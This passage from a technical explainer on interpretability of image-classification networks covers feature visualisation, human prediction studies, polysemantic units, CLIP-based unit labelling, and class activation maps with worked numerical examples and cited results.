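A single synthesised picture can also be too narrow. For one InceptionV1 unit, it showed a pair of eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The article then describes synthesising several pictures at once, with a penalty for similarity. For each picture, it calculates how strongly every pair of maps $i$ and $j$ in a layer responds at the same positions,

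$$G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\,a_j(p)$$

and penalises two pictures whose tables of $G$ values are alike. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed that the unit responds to fur texture, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The penalty has a drawback of its own, since the pressure to be different can add unrelated details, such as extra eyes.

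### Testing whether people can predict a response

A label or a set of example pictures is useful if it helps someone predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with feature maps from InceptionV1. Participants saw reference pictures for a map and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. One photograph came from those that activated the map most, and the other from those that activated it least. The references were either pictures synthesised with the 2017 method or ImageNet photographs.

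| Reference pictures | Correct with synthesised pictures | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | about 65% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50% correct, and participants without any references did little better. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, 82% correct means that they knew it in 64% of the trials, and 92% correct means 84%. With photographs, participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people without, and participants did not do significantly better on maps the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

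This result was surprising because synthesised pictures are meant to isolate what a unit responds to, and Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline. Photographs might have had an unfair advantage because the two test pictures were also photographs. The researchers reply that people want to know how a network treats real photographs, which is a fair answer for most uses. They also say they made the task as easy as they could, so the scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

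Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, then tested whether people could predict the effect of covering part of a picture. They took a photograph that strongly activated an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covering a different place. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants chose the copy that they thought still activated the unit more. They were right 68% of the time with nine synthesised reference images and 60% with no references. Accuracy was 66% to 67% when the references were photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

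*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the accuracy people reach with it minus the accuracy they reach without it. The synthesised pictures raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the covering task and about 30 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the covering task's higher baseline, since many people could probably guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. But the covering task is also a closer test of a label like "dog's eye", and the references helped little in that task.

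Three years after the first experiments, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer networks are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they repeated the choice between a strongly and a weakly activating photograph for 767 units in nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about 1 million pictures and others on 400 million.

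When people had photographs as references, they were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Synthesised pictures helped less than photographs for every network tested with them. The researchers did not use them for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to produce them.

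### What the strongest examples leave out

The same study shows that this understanding is narrow. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference pictures the same but chose the two test photographs from less extreme parts of the unit's range, at its 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. They did this for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained on pictures and captions. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling for almost all units as the photographs became less extreme. With synthesised references, it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile.

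A photograph at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation is still a strong example, but in a collection of 1.28 million pictures, about 12,800 activate the unit more strongly. Nine reference pictures are the top 0.0007%, so they show only a tiny part of the unit's range and are much less useful even slightly outside it. The units that were easiest to predict at the extremes were also not necessarily easy to predict elsewhere.

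In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) explain mathematically why a unit's strongest responses reveal so little about its other responses. For example, if $v$ is the fraction of a wheel that is visible, one unit might respond with $v$ and another with $v^{10}$. Both give 0 for no wheel and 1 for a whole wheel, so their strongest and weakest pictures are identical. But when 80% of the wheel is visible, the first responds with 0.80 and the second with 0.11.

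Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the pictures that produce them, and wants to predict its activation on another picture. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Any other rule is wrong by at least half the range for some unit with the same two pictures and activations. This holds even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the standard way, or that its response always rises with its inputs. The only exceptions are very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input.

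The proof is about guarantees, so it allows for the worst possible unit. Real units may be better behaved, and the human experiments show that people learn something from the strongest pictures. But the proof means that researchers will still need to check the rest of the range, however well they synthesise those pictures.

The researchers also tested whether the network processes synthesised pictures in the same way as photographs. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit corresponds to a class, so the correct label is known. For each class, they fed the synthesised picture through the network and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those from photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

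The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthesised cat resembled photographs of cats no more than it resembled photographs of flowers or pizzas. Some difference in the early layers is expected because a synthesised picture can have unusual colours and textures, but the similarity stayed low even in layers whose units respond to parts of objects. A synthesised picture can therefore activate a unit by a different route through the network than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose synthesised pictures showed patterns the researchers had chosen, although the networks classified photographs almost as before. They recommend using synthesised pictures to form ideas about a unit and other methods to test those ideas.

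### Units with several meanings

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, as the InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts does. Looking only at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly can miss this. Suppose cat faces give a unit activations between 8 and 10, and car fronts give it activations between 5 and 7. If the collection contains thousands of cat faces, the top 60 pictures will all show cats. Workers like those in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues would label the unit "cat" with a precision of 100%, although a car could activate it at 70% of its maximum. If cat faces and car fronts both reached 10, the top pictures would be a mixture, and the unit would have a low precision.

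Network dissection covers more of the range but records only the best-matching concept, so it would also label this unit a cat detector. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether their harder test pictures might come from a separate type of behaviour. They concluded that this was unlikely because each unit's activations formed a smooth distribution without separate peaks. But the distribution could also have a single peak if the activations for cats and cars overlapped, as they would if the ranges in the example were 5 to 10 and 4 to 9.

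Choosing pictures from the whole range of activations is a simple precaution. *Feature Visualization* lists this as a major advantage of dataset pictures, because a synthesised picture usually shows only the extreme. For the cat and car unit, a row of pictures with activations near 6 would show the cars. The least-activating patches are evidence that the bottom of the range is useful too. Borowski and colleagues also found that people predicted better when they saw the most weakly activating pictures as well as the most strongly activating ones, and three participants said the weakest were important to their decisions.

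If single units have mixed meanings, a combination of maps, called a direction, may match a concept more cleanly. For example, a direction might be 0.6 times one map plus 0.8 times another. *Feature Visualization* describes adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit, which gave a picture of a black and white mosaic. Random directions often seemed to have a clear meaning too, but less often than single units did. This suggests that single units are a reasonable place to start, though they aren't the only possible building blocks.

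### Labels from vision-language models

Testing units with people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that applying their method to all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 US dollars. Newer methods get labels from a vision-language model, such as the widely used CLIP, which is trained on pictures and their captions and can score how well a text fits a picture.

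*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) describes two of these methods. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score every picture in a dataset for a concept such as "striped". It then finds the unit whose activations over the same pictures follow those scores most closely, so weak and moderate responses count as well as strong ones. WWW uses only the pictures that strongly activate a unit and labels the unit with every concept whose average CLIP score on those pictures is above a threshold. It can give one unit several labels, but like a display of the top pictures, it ignores weaker responses.

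Scoring whole pictures can also give a unit the wrong label. A photograph of an aeroplane on a runway scores high for "aeroplane" wherever the unit is active in it, so a unit that responds to runways could be labelled "aeroplane". Checking where in the picture the unit is active can catch this mistake.

Kuroki and Yamasaki made such a check with pictures in which people had marked the regions of objects, parts, colours and materials. They measured how well the maps that a method linked to each concept fitted the marked region. The table shows the ResNet-50 results for one of their measures, the energy-based pointing game, which is the share of a heat map's total value that falls inside the region. Their own method, CE-FAM, represents a concept by a weighted sum of many maps.

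| Type of concept | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 19.7% | 17.9% | 23.3% |
| Parts | 6.0% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Colours | 15.6% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Materials | 17.0% | 12.4% | 14.7% |
| Average | 14.6% | 11.7% | 15.4% |

Even for objects, about 80% of the activity in the maps that CLIP-Dissect and WWW chose lay outside the object. A heat map spread evenly over the picture would score only the share of the picture that the concept covers, and parts are usually small, so these numbers look worse than they are. The test also starts from a concept and looks for a map, whereas someone labelling a unit starts from the map. Still, given the low scores, a good match in CLIP's scores is weak evidence about what a map responds to at a given place. In the examples that Kuroki and Yamasaki examined, one concept matched several maps, one map matched several concepts, and the map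 with the highest score did not always fit best in a given picture.

Combining maps improved the score on this measure only slightly, from 14.6% to 15.4%. The gain was larger on the researchers' other two measures, where the averages rose from 33.4% to 36.1% and from 19.9% to 24.7%. On both of those, CE-FAM did best on objects but worse than CLIP-Dissect on colours. Kuroki and Yamasaki proposed a new measure together with their method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

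Automatic methods can also estimate how understandable a unit is without naming it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's example pictures into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates scores from them. One score, clarity, measures how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, and another, polysemanticity, measures whether they contain several distinct meanings. The researchers ran user studies to compare such scores with human judgement. This check is necessary because simpler measures have failed. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict which units people would find easy to understand from the units' activation patterns. Units with a sharply localised response were not reliably easier to understand than units with a spread-out one, and units that responded to few pictures were no easier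 than units that responded to many.

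## How a map's strength enters the class score at the last layer

Each final map in ResNet-50 adds exactly its strength times its weight for that class to a class score, whatever pattern the map responds to. Training tends to give useful weights to maps whose strength differs between classes. The strongest map in a picture can still lower the correct class's score, or raise every score equally and leave the prediction unchanged.

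### Adding up the score by map or by position

Let $a_k(j)$ be the activation of map $k$ at position $j$, $N$ the number of positions, $w_{k,c}$ the weight between map $k$ and class $c$, and $b_c$ the constant for the class. With $F_k$ as the map's strength, the class score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{k,c}\,F_k \qquad\qquad F_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_k(j)$$

The calculation contains only multiplications and additions, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. Imagine a table with a row for every map and a column for every position, where each cell holds the map's class weight times its activation there. For one class in ResNet-50, the table has 2,048 rows and 49 columns. Averaging each row gives the contribution of each map. Adding up each column first gives

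$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j M_c(j) \qquad\qquad M_c(j) = \sum_k w_{k,c}\,a_k(j)$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Its average plus the bias equals the class score, so the CAM divides the score, apart from the bias, exactly among positions. The original version sums each map's activations instead of averaging them, which only makes the weights $N$ times smaller for the same score. It also sets the bias to zero, because the bias had little or no effect on classification accuracy.

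Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, distinguish between a map's weight, which is the same for all pictures, and the product of weight and strength, which explains the score of one picture. They also show that several later methods reduce to CAM in this kind of network. Raising any activation in map $k$ by 1 raises the map's strength by $1/N$ and the score by $w_{k,c}/N$, so the gradient is the same at every position. Grad-CAM multiplies a map by the average of its gradients, and HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the two methods give the same result here. If further layers follow the map, the gradients can differ between positions, and researchers have to estimate the map's contribution.

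*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) connects CAM to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. If the players are the positions in the final maps and the payoff is the class score, the amount a position adds does not depend on when it joins, so its Shapley value is its CAM value divided by $N$.

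### A worked example with three maps

Suppose a network has three final maps of 2 by 2 positions, two of its classes are dog and cat, and both biases are zero. One picture produces these activations:

| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Strength | Dog weight | Cat weight | Adds to dog | Adds to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
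| Ear | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Whisker | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 2.4 |
| Class score | | | | | | | | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The cat score is 0.9 higher than the dog score. The fur map is the strongest, but it adds 0.4 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The whisker map shifts the difference by 3.9 towards cat, and the ear map, the weakest of the three, shifts it by 3.0 towards dog.

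Doubling the ear map's activation to 16 would double its contribution to the dog score, from 2.0 to 4.0, consistent with the rule that stronger maps contribute more. The dog score would rise to 2.9 and the cat score would fall to 0.8, so the prediction would change.

Adding up the weighted activations at each position gives the class activation maps:

| Position | Dog CAM | Cat CAM | Cat minus dog |
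|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Top right | 8.4 | −3.6 | −12.0 |
| Bottom left | −2.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Bottom right | −2.6 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Average | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

At the top right, the dog CAM is 0.1 × 4 + 1.0 × 8 = 8.4. In each bottom cell, it is 0.1 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −2.6. Heat maps usually hide negative values, so the dog heat map would show one bright cell at the ear and leave the whiskers blank. A viewer could conclude that the whiskers didn't matter, although the two whisker cells together lowered the dog score by 1.3.

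If dog and cat are the only classes, softmax gives dog a probability of 0.29 and cat 0.71. The effect of a map's strength on the probability depends on the weights of all the classes:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial F_k} = p_c\Big(w_{k,c} - \sum_m p_m\,w_{k,m}\Big)$$

The fur map's two weights are equal, so the difference in brackets is zero. For the dog probability, the ear map's value is 0.31 and the whisker map's is −0.27. Cai proves that, likewise, a heat map for the probability depends on the differences between the target class's heat map and those of the other classes.

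### Why training gives strong maps useful weights

During training, the loss for a picture is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. A small change in a class weight changes the score by that amount times the map's strength, so

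$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{k,c}} = (p_c - y_c)\,F_k$$

The size of a weight's correction is thus the network's error on the class times the strength of the map. Suppose that the picture in the example shows a dog. The dog probability is 0.71 too low, and the cat probability is 0.71 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the dog weights as follows, and the cat weights by the same amounts in the opposite direction:

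| Map | Strength | Change in dog weight | Change in contribution to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | +0.28 | +1.14 |
| Whisker | 3 | +0.21 | +0.64 |
| Ear | 2 | +0.14 | +0.28 |

The change in a map's contribution grows with the square of its strength, because the strength multiplies both the correction to the weight and the weight itself when the score is computed. The fur map provides more than half of the total correction of 2.06, although fur doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. If the next picture shows a furry cat that the network takes for a dog, the training step moves the fur weights back. Over many pictures, the changes to the fur weights largely cancel, while the changes to the ear weights add up if dogs activate the ear map more than cats do.

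Most training also uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss over the $n$ training pictures. At the optimum the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_{i,c} - y_{i,c})\,F_{i,k} + 2\lambda\,w_{k,c} = 0$$

Here $i$ numbers the training pictures. Solving for the weight gives

$$w_{k,c} = \frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_i (y_{i,c} - p_{i,c})\,F_{i,k}$$

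Each picture of the class being scored adds the map's strength to the sum, multiplied by the probability the network assigns to other classes. Each picture of another class subtracts the map's strength, multiplied by the probability the network wrongly assigns to the class being scored. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) prove this formula in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. It holds for any weights where the gradient is zero, even if better weights exist.

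The researchers use the formula to trace a class score back to the training pictures that raise or lower it. In one example, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. Many of the training pictures that most lowered the antelope score showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as the other animal. Ordinary training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so they optimised the last layer further before applying the formula. The outputs that the formula reconstructed for a VGG-16 network then had a correlation of almost 1 with the real ones.

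One of the formula's three consequences for map strength is that a map with the same strength in every picture gets zero weights, however strong it is. This holds if weight decay doesn't apply to the bias, because the errors $y_{i,c} - p_{i,c}$ for each class then add up to zero at the optimum. A map's weights depend on how its strength varies with the class.

Each map's weights also add up to zero across all the classes, because the errors for any one picture add up to zero. In a network whose only classes are dog and cat, the fur map couldn't keep a weight of 0.1 for both. It could in a network that also has classes for cars and boats, if the weights for those classes were negative.

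The third consequence directly supports the rule. If two maps always show the same pattern but one is twice as strong, the formula gives the stronger map twice the weight. The stronger map then contributes four times as much to the score, which is 80% of the pair's total contribution.

A map behaves differently when it carries information that no other map has. For example, with one dog and one cat in the training set and $\lambda = 0.1$, an ear map with a strength of 2 for the dog and 0 for the cat has an optimal dog weight of 0.82 and adds 1.6 to the dog's score. If the map were ten times as strong, its weight would fall to 0.26 and its contribution would rise to 5.2. The weight falls by a smaller factor than the strength rises because the penalty holds the weight down when the map is weak. These results assume fixed maps, whereas real training changes the maps and weights together.

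### Strong maps that lower the score or cancel out

Maps with negative weights for a class are often active on objects of that class. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) explain this with a map that responds to the bodies of cats. Its weight is positive for cat and negative for dog. Cats' and dogs' bodies look alike, so the map is also active on a dog's body and lowers the dog score.

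To see how common this is, they built one class activation map from the maps with positive weights and another from the maps with negative weights. They then measured how much of each one's active area lay inside the hand-drawn box around the object. The distributions of this share were almost identical for the two, on ImageNet and on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Strong activity on the object is therefore weak evidence of whether a map raises or lowers the score.

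A map with the same weight for every class can look important without affecting the softmax probabilities, because it adds the same amount to every class score. If the fur map's weights for dog and cat both rose from 0.1 to 1.1, the scores would become 4.9 and 5.8, and the probabilities would still be 0.29 and 0.71. Yet the fur map would appear to contribute 4.4 to each class, more than any other map. The dog CAM would also rise by 4 everywhere, taking the bottom cells from −2.6 to 1.4, so the heat map would show the whisker area as support for dog.

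Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrate this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* with a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top left corner of all the final maps, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every class score. The network's probabilities stayed the same for every picture. In their examples, GradCAM heat maps for the class scores moved to the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heat maps for the probabilities did not change.

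This was a deliberate modification, and weight decay on the class weights pushes shared weights towards zero. The loss alone can't remove them, because its gradient with respect to the added amount is zero. An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing two classes, or by subtracting from each weight the map's average weight over all classes. In the example, the subtraction gives the fur map weights of 0 and 0, the ear map 0.75 and −0.75, and the whisker map −0.65 and 0.65. The cat score is still 0.9 above the dog score.

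Using the probability as the target also removes the shared part. However, with two classes, the probability's gradient contains the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is 0.21 in the example but only 0.001 when the network is 99.9% certain. A map can then have almost no measurable effect on the probability just because the network has plenty of other evidence. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compares the two choices in detail.

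### Rescaling a map without changing the network

ReLU keeps proportions, so multiplying everything that enters it by 10 multiplies the map by 10. Suppose someone does this to the ear map and divides its class weights by 10:

| Ear map | Peak | Strength | Dog weight | Cat weight | Adds to dog | Adds to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Rescaled | 80 | 20 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

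Every class score is unchanged for every picture, but the ear map has gone from the weakest of the three maps to the strongest. A ranking by strength or by weight therefore partly reflects how the network happens to divide a product between the map and its weight. A ranking by contribution is unaffected because the contribution is the product itself.

The weight penalty in training differs between the two versions. The rescaled map has smaller class weights, which lower the penalty, but the filter that produces it has larger weights, which raise it. This limits how much strength and weight can differ in scale, but it doesn't make the strengths of different maps comparable.

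An analyst can make strengths more comparable across maps by dividing each map's strength by that map's average or spread over many pictures. The result shows whether a map is unusually strong for its own range, but the map's effect on a class score still depends on its weight for that class.

### Average pooling and max pooling

Some networks replace global average pooling with global max pooling, which keeps each map's highest activation. In the example, this reverses the order of the maps, from fur (4), whisker (3) and ear (2) by strength to ear (8), whisker (6) and fur (4) by peak. With the same weights, max pooling would give dog 0.4 + 8.0 − 3.0 = 5.4 and cat 0.4 − 4.0 + 4.8 = 1.2, so the network would predict dog instead of cat. A network trained with max pooling would learn different weights, but each map's contribution would still be its weight times its peak.

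Zhou and colleagues expected the choice between average and max pooling to affect what the maps learn. Low activations anywhere in a map reduce its average, so with average pooling the network gains from responding to all the parts of an object that help identify it. With max pooling, only the highest activation affects the score, so responding to one highly distinctive part is enough. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) explains that max pooling passes the gradient back to a single position in each map during training, while average pooling spreads it equally over all positions. The paper suggests that max pooling therefore produces maps that point to distinctive parts, while average pooling produces maps that cover the whole object and some of the nearby background.

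To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed GoogLeNet's later layers, so that the final maps had 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7, and added a layer of 1,024 filters before the pooling. They fine-tuned the network on ImageNet's category labels, without any information about where the objects were. To locate an object, they drew a box around the largest connected area where the class activation map (CAM) exceeded 20% of its maximum.

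The table gives top-5 errors on the validation images. A localisation counts as correct if at least one of the network's five predictions has the right category and a box whose intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Network and method | Classification error | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Modified GoogLeNet, average pooling, CAM | 13.2% | 43.0% |
| Modified GoogLeNet, max pooling, CAM | 13.9% | 45.3% |
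| Original GoogLeNet, 7 by 7 maps, CAM | 11.3% | 49.3% |
| GoogLeNet, gradient of the class score | not reported | 50.6% |

Average pooling reduced the localisation error by 2.3 points. Up to 0.7 points of this may come from better classification, because a box counts only if its category is right. The finer maps made a larger difference, since the original GoogLeNet also uses average pooling and its localisation error was 6.3 points higher. Zhou and colleagues report that classification accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. Removing the fully connected layers from AlexNet lowered its top-1 accuracy by 8.5 points, but adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the loss.

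On the test images, the average-pooling network had a localisation error of 42.9%. A more elaborate rule that draws several boxes per image lowered it to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. But a GoogLeNet trained with boxes reached 26.7%, so the comparison with AlexNet makes the method look closer to box-trained networks than it is.

The advantage of average pooling also depends on how the network is trained. *Hide-and-Seek* (2018) hid random patches of the training pictures, which forces a network to use several parts of an object. The table shows how often AlexNet located the object when the method received the correct category:

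| Training | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.90% | 50.40% |
| With hidden patches | 58.43% | 59.27% |

Hiding patches improved max pooling by almost 9 points, which put it slightly ahead. This fits the explanation by Zhou and colleagues, because a network with max pooling can no longer rely on one part if that part is sometimes missing.

### Why small maps can have large weights

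Average pooling also affects the weights. In one example from Bae and colleagues, one map responds to a bird's head and another to its body. Their peaks are similar, at 59.2 and 64.7, but the body covers a much larger area.

| Map | Strength | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.100 |
| Body | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.099 |

The body map is four times as strong, but the head map's weight is four times as large, so the two contribute almost the same amount. Bae and colleagues conclude that average pooling leads training to give larger weights to maps with small active areas. The same kind of compensation gave the ear map a smaller weight when it became ten times as strong. A small map is most likely to get a larger weight when it carries information that the larger maps lack, as a bird's head map often does, rather than repeating part of a larger map.

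The large weights make CAMs concentrate on small areas. At their peaks, the head map adds roughly 2.5 to the CAM and the body map about 0.6, even though both add the same amount to the score. A program that keeps only the brightest part of the CAM therefore draws a box around the head.

Bae and colleagues tested three changes. The first, thresholded average pooling, averages only the activations above a fraction of the map's peak, such as 10%, and requires retraining the network. In the three-map example, it would give fur 4, ear 8 and whisker 6, the same as their peaks. The second sets negative class weights to zero when building the CAM. The third sets the box threshold relative to the CAM's 90th percentile, so that a few extremely bright positions have less influence.

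The table shows how often VGG16 got both the category and the box right with its first guess:

| Change | Birds (CUB-200-2011) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CAM) | 37.05% | 41.91% |
| Thresholded average pooling | 48.53% | 45.29% |
| Negative weights set to zero | 44.15% | 42.39% |
| Percentile threshold | 48.45% | 44.04% |
| All three | 61.30% | 45.40% |

The gains were much larger on the birds. Bae and colleagues suggest this is because bird species differ only in small details, so an ordinary CAM covers less of the object. Part of the gain from thresholded pooling comes from better classification, as accuracy on the birds rose from 69.95% to 74.91%.

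Setting the negative weights to zero gives better boxes, but the CAM's average then no longer matches the class score. In the worked example, the dog CAM becomes 0.4, 8.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 2.4, while the dog score is 0.9. Removing the evidence against the class helps to outline the object, but that evidence was part of the score. Cai similarly criticizes several later CAM methods for confusing locating an object with explaining a prediction.

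### What later localisation work changed

By 2019, newer methods had raised the best published result for getting both the category and the box right from CAM's 49.4% to 62.3% on the birds, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue that much of this improvement came from how researchers chose settings such as the box threshold. Some had tuned them on the test pictures, which gave their methods information about object locations that CAM had not had.

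They therefore gave every method the same small set of pictures with known locations and 30 random tries to find good settings. They tested the methods on three networks and three collections of photographs, with scores that don't depend on a fixed threshold. CAM averaged 64.5. The five later methods tested on all the collections averaged between 0.5 and 3.7 points lower, and a sixth, tested only on ImageNet, scored 9.9 points below CAM there. A simple network trained directly on the pictures with known locations reached 72.3, and a blob in the centre of every picture scored 50.5.

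Choe and colleagues also explain why no method can always recover an object's outline from category labels. Pictures of ducks often contain more water than duck's feet, so water may be better evidence for "duck" than feet are. Any threshold that keeps the feet then also keeps the water. A CAM that highlights the water outlines the duck badly but may correctly explain the score, so localisation results are only an indirect test of how well CAM explains scores.

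Their comparison did not include the changes by Bae and colleagues, who ran a similar test. On the OpenImages30K dataset, the changes improved CAM by 1.5 to 2.9 points in three networks, using a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. This is much less than the gain of about 24 points with VGG16 on the birds, although the measures differ.

Newer networks produce different feature maps. In *CAM Back Again*, Yasuki and Taki (2024) tested ordinary CAM on three convolutional networks with unusually large filters. One of them, RepLKNet, has filters up to 31 positions wide. Its CAM box overlapped the true one by at least half in 90.99% of the bird pictures, compared with 73.2% for ResNet-50. RepLKNet also used larger pictures and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

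These networks still have maps with small active areas and large weights. In ConvNeXt and SLaK, the maps with weights furthest from zero, positive or negative, tended to have small active areas. RepLKNet did not show this pattern overall, but its maps with large positive weights were active in smaller areas than its maps with small positive weights.

Yasuki and Taki also repeated the comparison between maps with positive and negative weights. Each number is the percentage of pictures in which a CAM built from only one group of maps gave a good box:

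| Network | ImageNet, positive weights | ImageNet, negative weights | Birds, positive weights | Birds, negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.0 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| SLaK | 55.5 | 54.5 | 66.6 | 65.7 |
| RepLKNet | 60.1 | 7.4 | 79.0 | 30.9 |

In ConvNeXt and SLaK, the maps that lower the correct class's score locate the object just as well as the maps that raise it. In RepLKNet, far fewer of the maps with negative weights are active, so a strong map is more likely to raise the correct class's score. The relation between strength and contribution can therefore differ between networks, even when the last layer computes the score in the same way.

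The researchers attribute the better boxes mainly to maps that cover the whole object. To show this, they calculated the first principal component of RepLKNet's maps, which is the pattern that accounts for the most variation among them. It gave a good box for 93.6% of the bird pictures, slightly more than the CAM did, although it doesn't use the class weights. The same method reached 83.3% with ConvNeXt and only 30.5% with SLaK, whose filters are the widest of the three at 51 positions.

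## Measuring the contribution of maps in earlier layers

A map in the last layer of ResNet-50 has one weight for each class, but a map in an earlier layer does not, because more filters and ReLUs lie between it and the class score. Its effect on the score depends on the other maps and on where in the picture it is active. Researchers therefore estimate a weight from gradients, or remove the map and measure how the score changes. The gradient methods match each other at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, but they can differ elsewhere. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used, can highlight parts of a picture that the network cannot use.

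### Why an earlier map has no fixed weight

Suppose two earlier maps, A and B, have a single position each, and a later unit computes ReLU(A + B − 4). The unit's class weight is 1, so its activation is the class score. If A is 3 and B is 0, the score is 0, and removing A changes nothing. If B is 3, the score is 2, and removing A lowers it to 0. If B is 6, the score is 5, and removing A lowers it to 2. A has the same strength each time, but removing it lowers the score by 0, 2 or 3, depending on B.

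A map's contribution also depends on where it is active. For example, InceptionV1's car unit responds more to a wheel low in its input window than to one higher up. In VGG-16, position matters even for the final maps, because the fully connected layers after them have a separate weight for every position.

In a ReLU network, a small enough change to the activations normally leaves the same units active. Within that range, the score is a linear function of the activations:

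$$s_c = \beta_c + \sum_k\sum_j g_k(j)\,a_k(j) \qquad\qquad g_k(j) = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_k(j)}$$

The notation is the same as for the last layer, plus $g_k(j)$ for the gradient of each activation and $\beta_c$ for the effect of the later layers' biases. Each map's grid of gradients replaces its class weight. At the last layer of ResNet-50, every gradient in a map equals $w_{k,c}/N$, so the formula becomes the usual sum of weight times strength. In the example with B at 6, both gradients are 1 and $\beta_c$ is −4, which gives 3 + 6 − 4 = 5.

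The formula is exact for this image, but a large change can switch units on or off and alter the gradients. When B is 3, A's gradient times its activation is 3, but removing A lowers the score by only 2.

### Grad-CAM: one average gradient per map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reduced each grid of gradients to its average and used that as the map's weight:

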